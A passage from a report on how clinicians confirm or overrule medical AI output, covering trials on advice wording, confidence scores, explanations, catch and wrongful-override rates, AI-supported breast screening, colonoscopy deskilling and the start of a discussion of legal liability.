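If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 20% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 raises this to about 41%, and an odds ratio of 1.57 raises it to about 28%. Clinicians gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags but ignored the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, flags helped clinicians resist a model whose bias was obvious, but a subtler bias might have influenced them.

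The comparison between the two wordings is also imperfect because the instruction groups received advice on every call, while the flag groups received a message only when the model suspected violence. Some of the instruction's larger effect may have come from explicit advice to send medical help, which the flag groups never saw.

The estimates are fairly imprecise. With biased flags, the clinicians' odds ratio for African-American men was 1.12, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found with instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their summaries stated race and religion outright, and that a name or an accent might have triggered prejudices that the summaries did not. The choice between police and medical help is also not strictly medical, and the results measure disparities and how closely participants followed the model, but not how often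 either wording led to the right decision.

### One answer or several

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a list of options may not preserve more of the clinician's judgment than an instruction does, even if a flag does.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how the presentation of AI advice affected the decisions of 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians chose how much fluid to give or remove and the doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Across 6,928 past patients, the researchers estimated that the AI's choices were better than those of the original clinicians, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases. Physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.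 Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those told what to avoid. They also did better than physicians without AI and those given options to consider, but these differences were not statistically significant. Their performance is still surprising given how poor the advice was. Many seem to have used it as a starting point and moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as one with a little more fluid. They chose a neighbouring treatment in 38.8% of decisions when the advice was poor,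 compared with 25.5% for physicians without AI, although this difference was not significant. When the advice was good, they did so much less often than physicians without AI.

Physicians shown a single recommendation chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. A list of options to consider also made physicians more likely to choose the treatments on it, with no sign that they could tell good lists from bad ones. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". When a list of options to avoid included a good treatment, physicians mostly did not choose it.

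People may generally be less likely to follow advice about what not to do than advice about what to do. *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, a laboratory experiment outside medicine, found that people were more likely to take positively phrased advice. In the sepsis experiment, 23 participants said they would rather see what to do.

The sepsis and hotline results differ partly because the tasks differ. A hotline participant who doubted the advice could only choose the opposite response, whereas a physician treating sepsis could adjust a dose. A radiologist deciding whether there is a bleed faces a choice more like the hotline participant's.

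Ranked lists of diagnoses also did poorly in the randomised GPT-4 experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with images and a short history. The radiologists typed their own diagnosis after seeing no AI output, a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When the AI's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw it at the top of a list gave the same wrong answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For those who saw a single diagnosis, the range was 25% to 31%.

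The study suggests that doctors treat a list of five possible diagnoses as complete and stop thinking of others. That can only be part of the reason, because the correct diagnosis was missing from the list in just four of the 20 cases. In three others it was on the list but not ranked first.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the outputs shown with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration depends on the patients as well as the software, because a flag is more likely to be right where bleeds are common. If the developer calibrated the "78%" on scans that often contained a bleed, the figure would badly mislead radiologists at a hospital like the Danish one, where few scans contained one.

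A high confidence score also discourages clinicians from disagreeing. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* describes a scoring system under which clinicians overrode only 1.7% of predictions shown with 90–99% confidence, and presents this as evidence of greater trust. But if these predictions are well calibrated and have an average confidence of 95%, five in every 100 are wrong. Clinicians override fewer than two in every 100, so they accept at least three wrong predictions even if every override is justified.

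AI output can also make clinicians more confident in their own judgment, whether or not it improves that judgment. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their rating on the standard scale for suspected cancer changed in only 9.7%. No residents reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain some of the increase in confidence.

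In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They were somewhat more confident with the AI than without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Their confidence did not track whether the AI was right. A hospital that asked clinicians how sure they were before letting them confirm an output would therefore learn little about which confirmations to recheck.

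### Highlighted image regions

Some imaging software colours the parts of an image that most influenced its output. In theory, a doctor who sees that the software relied on an irrelevant area will distrust the diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

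Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a study in which participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. After two cases without AI, they saw six with AI predictions, and about half the participants also saw heat maps. In three of the six cases, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. In those cases, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

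Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Ordinary predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. Adding heat maps to biased predictions therefore improved accuracy by about two points, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives no good reason to rely on one.

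Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A coloured patch shows which part of the image influenced the model, but the doctor still has to work out why. The doctor could easily misread a patch over the ribs as a sign that the lung behind them influenced the model.

Specialists have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant, and it could reflect another look at the scans, because the surgeons saw the three versions in sequence. Highlighting may still help a radiologist find a small bleed quickly,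 but that is a different benefit from helping them notice that the model reasoned badly.

### Written explanations

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied when an explanation is worth checking. Across five experiments, 731 online participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that picked one of four exits and whose accuracy was usually 80%. Highlighting the AI's proposed route did not reduce reliance on wrong answers in small or medium mazes, but it did in the largest ones, because following a highlighted route there was far easier than finding one.

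Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than giving no explanation. Another version coloured the AI's route blue wherever it went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces overreliance only when checking it is easier than doing the task.

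The maze experiments favoured explanations because every wrong answer came with a route that crossed a wall. The reasoning given for a wrong diagnosis, however, can contain no visible mistake. Checking an explanation may also take as long as assessing the patient, for example if the explanation of a sepsis score lists 12 laboratory values.

In the GPT-4 radiology experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. This could fit the maze results, because a radiologist can compare a described feature with the image in seconds. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it produced step-by-step reasoning, with 80% of its diagnoses correct compared with 75% for single diagnoses.

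The researchers tried to separate the two effects in two ways. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after they adjusted for whether the AI was correct, but disappeared when they kept only cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. This second result is inconclusive because the restriction also removed cases where the AI's help may have mattered most.

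An explanation can help even when the AI is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people reading radiology reports sometimes moved from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation for an incorrect AI prediction, perhaps because they reconsidered their own reasoning along with the AI's. Older research often measured whether people liked an explanation. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a simple display of likelihoods was effective, while a written explanation alone did not increase satisfaction. However, satisfaction is a poor guide to safety, and the radiologists in the GPT-4 study found all the formats about equally helpful.

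### Fluent generated prose

Generated text can also persuade by being well written. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in chatbots depended on fluency, apparent authority and human-like presentation, and often did not match the chatbots' accuracy. That research concerns general users, and doctors may be more sceptical of medical text.

The GPT-4 experiment gives some reason to doubt that radiologists check step-by-step reasoning closely. If they had, mistakes in the reasoning should have made them more hesitant to accept the diagnosis. Yet when the diagnosis was correct, they followed it in 90.8% of cases with sound reasoning and 94.0% with faulty reasoning. They may have noticed the mistakes and correctly judged that the diagnosis still held, or they may have paid more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasoning.

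Fluent prose can also hide uncertainty. A drafting tool can write "no acute haemorrhage" in the same tone whether the estimated probability is 51% or 99%. A radiologist who reads 40 sentences in that tone has no indication of which ones to check first.

Developers could mark the doubtful sentences in a draft report or turn them into questions, such as "Is there blood along the left side?" Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessments phrased as questions improved people's judgment more than explanations did. The radiologist would at least have to answer each question before signing the report. Answering would take time, so a tool that asked 40 questions would save little time compared with writing the report from scratch.

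### What softer wording costs

In the hotline experiment, the flag avoided the significant disparities that biased instructions produced, but it also reduced the influence of unbiased advice on clinicians, from an odds ratio of 2.74 to 1.57.

A made-up example shows when this is a worthwhile trade-off. Suppose a clinician faces 1,000 yes-or-no cases and, working alone, would get 80% right, both in the cases the AI gets right and in those it gets wrong. When she disagrees with the AI, she switches to its answer half the time after an instruction and a quarter of the time after a flag.

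| AI accuracy | Wording | Her mistakes corrected | Her correct answers spoiled | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Instruction | 90 | 40 | +50 |
| 90% | Flag | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| 70% | Instruction | 70 | 120 | −50 |
| 70% | Flag | 35 | 60 | −25 |

The flag halves both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of right advice. Under these assumptions, the instruction is better if the AI is more accurate than the clinician, and the flag is better if the AI is less accurate. The calculation weights all errors equally, so a hospital that worries more about missed bleeds than false alarms might accept a lower net score.

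Softer wording would help more if it made clinicians more selective, resisting wrong advice while still following right advice. The hotline clinicians showed some of this selectivity when the advice came as flags. The sepsis physicians adapted advice most selectively when they saw a single recommendation.

Softer wording may also make care less consistent. *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, found that "strong" guideline recommendations had a fairly consistent effect on how often respondents intended to use a treatment, while "weak" ones led to widely different intentions. If doctors read AI suggestions the same way, some would respond to "consider referral" by sending a patient to a neurosurgeon, while others would keep a similar patient on the ward.

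The made-up example doesn't fit the sepsis experiment. There, the single recommendation was optimal only 31.8% of the time, while physicians without AI chose optimally in 47.1% of decisions. The experiment showed no sign that this advice made physicians' decisions worse, even though it should have. The likely reason is that physicians could alter the recommended treatment. A confirmation screen that offered only "accept" and "reject" would have made such changes harder.

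## How often clinicians catch AI errors and overrule correct output

Clinicians who confirm AI outputs correct some errors but also replace some correct outputs with wrong decisions. Confirmation reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong.

Write *e* for the AI's error rate and *c* for the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects. Write *o* for the wrongful override rate, the share of correct outputs that she changes to a wrong decision. The error rate after confirmation is then

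$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,o$$

Suppose an AI is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and a clinician corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a fraction *o* of its correct outputs. The error rate after confirmation is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*. The first term is the AI errors she lets through, and the second is the errors she adds. Confirmation lowers the error rate only when she corrects more errors than she adds, which means *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*.

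Suppose the catch rate is 40% and the wrongful override rate is 3%. Both values are invented. In 1,000 cases, the results are:

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Error rate after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 8.7% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 29 | 4.1% |

The same clinician, working with the same care, lowers the error rate of the weaker software but doubles that of the better software. With these values, confirmation neither raises nor lowers the error rate when the AI is wrong about 7% of the time.

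The condition can also be written as a ratio. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If it is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely. In the example she is about 13 times as likely, which is enough for the first product but falls far short for the second.

### What the formula leaves out

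The three rates depend on one another. A clinician who is suspicious of the AI overrides more of its outputs, whether right or wrong, so her catch rate and her wrongful override rate both rise. If she rejected 30% of yes-or-no outputs at random, she would catch 30% of the errors and wrongly override 30% of the correct outputs. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wrongful override rate.

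The AI's error rate also affects the catch rate. A radiologist who encounters one error a month has less reason to look for the next than one who encounters five a day. The errors that remain in better software may also be harder for people to spot. A hospital shouldn't assume that its radiologists' catch rate with one product will hold for a more accurate one.

Errors also differ in harm, but the formula counts them equally. The Danish bleed detector did not flag 586 scans, eight of which contained a bleed. At the invented rates, a radiologist would find about three of the eight and report about 17 bleeds that weren't there, so errors would rise from eight to 22. Many hospitals would accept this increase, because a false alarm usually leads to another scan, while a missed bleed can be fatal.

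Finally, the formula compares confirmed AI output with unconfirmed AI output. If radiologists would read every scan anyway, the hospital also needs to know whether they do better with the AI than without it. Trials that compare only radiologists with and without the AI don't show whether the radiologist made the AI safer.

Researchers can make both comparisons when clinicians answer before and after seeing the AI's output, as in the seven clinical case studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026).

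### Images: wrong suggestions in reading experiments

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) estimated how often radiologists catch AI errors and how often they overrule correct output. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

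The catch rate is the share of mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion that the radiologists rated correctly. The wrongful override rate is the share of mammograms with a correct suggestion that they rated incorrectly. The last column shows the formula's result for an AI error rate of 30% (12 of 40).

| Readers | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Error rate after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
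| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 29% |

On these figures, the very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than the supposed AI, and the other two groups were less accurate than it. Experience more than doubled the catch rate but hardly changed the wrongful override rate.

Some of those wrongful overrides are probably ordinary disagreement, since radiologists often differ over neighbouring categories on the scale. The suggestions were also simulated, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI, which may differ from how they treat a product they have used for a year. Readers' scores can also fall on cases with wrong suggestions partly because they lack the help of a correct one, so not all of the gap is due to automation bias.

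*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, both with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

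The false marks misled none of the very experienced readers, but the wrong categories did mislead very experienced readers in the mammography experiment. This may be because an expert can inspect the spot an aneurysm mark points to and recognise it as normal, while a cancer category is a judgment about the whole image. But each group had only 30 readings, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

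Both experiments tested whether radiologists trust AI too much, but radiologists can also trust it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not consistently do so, partly because radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own reading. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this opposite of automation bias "algorithmic aversion". It raises the wrongful override rate in the formula.

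A mandatory confirmation rule can't easily correct both too much trust in AI output and too little. Urging radiologists to be more sceptical would help those who accept everything but harm those who already reject too much.

### Images: 100,000 scans in routine practice

Researchers can set the AI's error rate in an experiment, but hospitals can't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced FDA-authorised software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones.

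These agreement rates don't show whether the radiologists or the software was right. Radiologists rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was reliable, the software may have improved, or they may have started checking less closely.

To see why the distinction matters, suppose that 20 of every 100 positive findings were false throughout. The early radiologists, who rejected 30 of every 100 positive findings, must then have rejected at least 10 correct ones. The later radiologists, who rejected 12, must have accepted at least eight false ones.

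Individual radiologists also differed widely, with some rejecting half of the software's positive findings and others accepting nearly all. If the software performed about equally well for both groups, at least one group was making many mistakes. A hospital that relied on confirmation would protect its patients quite differently depending on who was on shift.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled with no change in patient mortality, and they suggest that the AI improved workflow without worsening outcomes. This is reassuring, but mortality data can miss diagnostic errors, because many patients survive a small missed clot and patients who take blood thinners unnecessarily usually survive too.

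### Text: physicians and language models

In trials of language models, physicians usually work from written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. Each had an hour for up to six cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, graders scored the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their next steps.

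The physicians' median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

The trial can't establish that the physicians overruled correct answers, because they typed their own questions and may never have received the answers that GPT-4 gave when the researchers prompted it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up trial with a custom version of GPT-4, cites lack of prompting skill as one proposed explanation. By contrast, a physician who signs a finished AI recommendation already has the answer in front of her.

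The result also depends on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about what to do for patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with conventional resources alone. Thorough answers score well on such questions, and a language model can remind a physician of steps she would have left out, which has little to do with catching the model's mistakes.

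*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which some physicians saw ChatGPT-4o recommendations containing deliberate errors and others saw only error-free ones. Although all the physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore the recommendations, those who saw the errors made significantly less accurate diagnoses.

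The comparison overstates automation bias, however, because the control group received correct advice. Suppose physicians would diagnose 70% of the cases correctly alone and 85% with correct advice. Physicians who ignored every wrong recommendation would score 70%, 15 points below the control group, even though the wrong advice had not affected their diagnoses. Researchers would need a third group without AI to separate the harm of wrong advice from the missing benefit of correct advice.

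*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to test a nudge meant to make them match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. This is the right aim, because a nudge that only made physicians more suspicious would lead them to catch more errors but also to override more correct advice.

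Results for text may not carry over to images, or vice versa. A written case usually contains everything the researchers consider relevant, so the physician and the model work from the same facts. In a hospital, the physician can also examine the patient and ask more questions. With images, the hard part is often noticing a small finding, and a mark on the right spot can help even if the radiologist is generally sceptical of the software.

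### MASAI: where radiologists and AI did well together

The strongest evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the screening results. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

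| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than those without it, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

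In the trial's main result, the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance, but it did not show that interval cancers fell. The university's headline, which refers to "fewer missed cancer cases", therefore goes further than the result.

Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is a good sign, but they leave assessment of the net benefit to later follow-up.

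#### What the workflow did differently

In most of the experiments above, the AI proposed an answer and the clinician decided whether to follow it. In MASAI, the AI mainly determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The second radiologist could see the first's conclusion, as was normal in this programme.

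The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but the software at first hid its marks on suspicious areas. They were supposed to turn the marks on only after reading the images. They could send difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

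The trial's designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should hesitate to recall a woman for a faint shadow when they know that cancer is rare among the scans they are reading, and look harder when they know it is common. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 examinations scoring 10 but in only about one in 5,000 scoring 1 to 7 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

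The radiologists still often disagreed with the software. In that first analysis, the AI placed 490 examinations in the highest-risk group. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. If none of the other 301 women had cancer, the radiologists caught 301 of the AI's 354 false alarms, or 85%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because any woman they did not recall who later developed cancer would count as a wrongful override.

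This is far above the 20% to 46% in the mammography experiment, but the tasks were different. The MASAI radiologists knew the score measured risk, and most women with a high score do not have cancer. Most of the radiologists also read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and they learned from follow-up tests which of their recalls had been right. The experiment's readers saw a specific category from a system that had just been right 10 times in a row.

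#### Missed cancers and unnecessary recalls

MASAI also illustrates the problem of unequal harm. Among 36,815 examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9, the radiologists recalled 440 women and found 36 cancers. If those scores are treated as AI findings of "no cancer", the radiologists corrected 36 AI errors and wrongly overrode 404 correct results. By a simple count of errors, which ignores differences in harm, the programme would have done better without the radiologists.

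Few people would accept that count, since it treats a recall that finds nothing as equal to a missed cancer. The radiologists recalled about 11 healthy women for each cancer they found. The error formula can't determine whether this is worthwhile, because that depends on values and costs.

How radiologists spend their time also matters. Only six of the 36 cancers were among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, while the other 30 were among the 6,351 that scored 8 or 9. At 50 examinations an hour, the reading speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours to find each cancer in the lower-scoring group and about four hours in the higher-scoring group.

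Radiologists also had information that the software lacked. They recalled 114 of the 440 women because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Such information can help a clinician catch errors without being better than the AI at reading images, which helps explain why the patient's history improved diagnoses in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

#### What other screening trials add

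MASAI shows that radiologists with AI did better at finding cancers than two radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the AI worked without radiologists, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening trial, comes closer to this comparison. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, so the software could not influence their reading. A mammogram that the AI rated above a set threshold went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

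This design keeps readers independent by hiding the AI's answer, whereas MASAI deliberately showed it to them. Both did reasonably well, which suggests that either approach can work, provided the programme has decided what each reader is supposed to contribute.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, groups studies by workflow. When AI sorted the examinations, detection stayed about the same and recalls fell by 11%. When AI replaced one human reader, detection hardly changed, but the change in recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise, mostly because some programmes recalled a woman if either reader was suspicious. When a single radiologist saw AI marks while reading, detection may have risen by 31%, but this estimate comes from two US studies and does not rule out a fall.

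Detection stayed stable in the sorting studies partly because each study set its threshold to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity. The figures still show that the rule for combining two opinions can matter as much as the quality of either one. The same radiologist and software can produce many unnecessary recalls under one rule and few under another.

MASAI's results may change over time. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI once it has proved reliable. The AI group had 20% more detected cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. Growing trust would have helped in the trial because the software was often right about cancers that people overlooked, but the same trust would do harm after a faulty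 update.

### Loss of skill: the colonoscopy study

A clinician who lets software find things for her may become worse at finding them herself. Her catch rate would then fall even if the confirmation step stayed the same. In the invented example, a drop in the catch rate from 40% to 30% would raise the break-even AI error rate from 7% to 9%.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such an effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the live video, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the centres introduced the software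 with those done without AI in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

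The other measures were less alarming. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The total number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

#### Objections to the design

The centres did not randomly assign patients to the period before or after AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the two groups a major concern, and notes that the paper does not say clearly whether all the later patients examined without AI came from the randomised part of the project. The study also lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for growths. A quicker withdrawal could lower detection without any loss of skill.

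The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The workload therefore rose as the AI arrived, which gave doctors a reason to hurry, and the kind of patient may have changed at the same time.

In the later period, detection was also lower when doctors used the software. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before its introduction, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Busier clinics or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI, which is the pattern seen here. Loss of skill could produce the same pattern if the software made up for only part of it, so the data don't show which explanation is correct.

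Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But then it is also surprising that a few months of part-time AI use would erode them. A lapse in attention seems more plausible. Doctors used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively on days without them, and the researchers themselves suggest that such doctors become less motivated and less focused. A lapse in attention might also be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

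Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, prefer the term "skill reallocation", since doctors may spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

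Other evidence is mixed. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from the software over time. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, which both Budzyń and colleagues and Zhou cite, found that doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the software was on. The experiment shows that doctors search differently while using AI, but not that the change persists without it.

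The colonoscopy result comes from a task in which doctors search moving video and have seconds to notice something. It is weak evidence about physicians who read written treatment recommendations. They may lose a different skill, such as thinking of diagnoses that nobody has suggested, which a study of adenomas can't measure.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance separately with and without AI, and schedule regular practice with the software switched off. Both are practical for colonoscopy, where a doctor can work without the software for a day. For scans, a hospital that already records radiologists' judgments before revealing the AI's output can track their unaided accuracy monthly without withholding the AI from any patient.

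## Who is legally liable after a clinician confirms or rejects AI output

If a clinician does not catch an AI error and it injures a patient, the patient can seek compensation from the clinician, the hospital or the developer. Claims against clinicians and hospitals are usually for negligence, which requires proof of fault. A claim against the developer may be for negligence or product liability. Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, in many legal systems without proof of fault. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about doctors, drugs and machines.

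### What a patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably competent clinician would have done) and thereby caused the injury. Doctors owe a duty of care to their own patients, so most disputes are about the other two points.

Courts rely heavily on expert witnesses to establish the standard of care. Under the *Bolam* test in England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what she did. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. American states word their tests differently but also generally compare the doctor with competent colleagues. A radiologist who reads a head CT carefully and misses a bleed has probably not been negligent if many competent colleagues would also have missed it.

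The patient must also show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. If a bleed was already beyond treatment, a radiologist who carelessly missed it did not cause the patient's death. A radiologist who clicks "agree" on 100 scans without opening them faces no negligence claim until a patient is injured as a result.

### Eight combinations of advice and response

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) applied these principles to AI recommendations in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. According to Radiology Business's summary, they argue that physicians are liable under current law only if they depart from the standard of care and an injury results.

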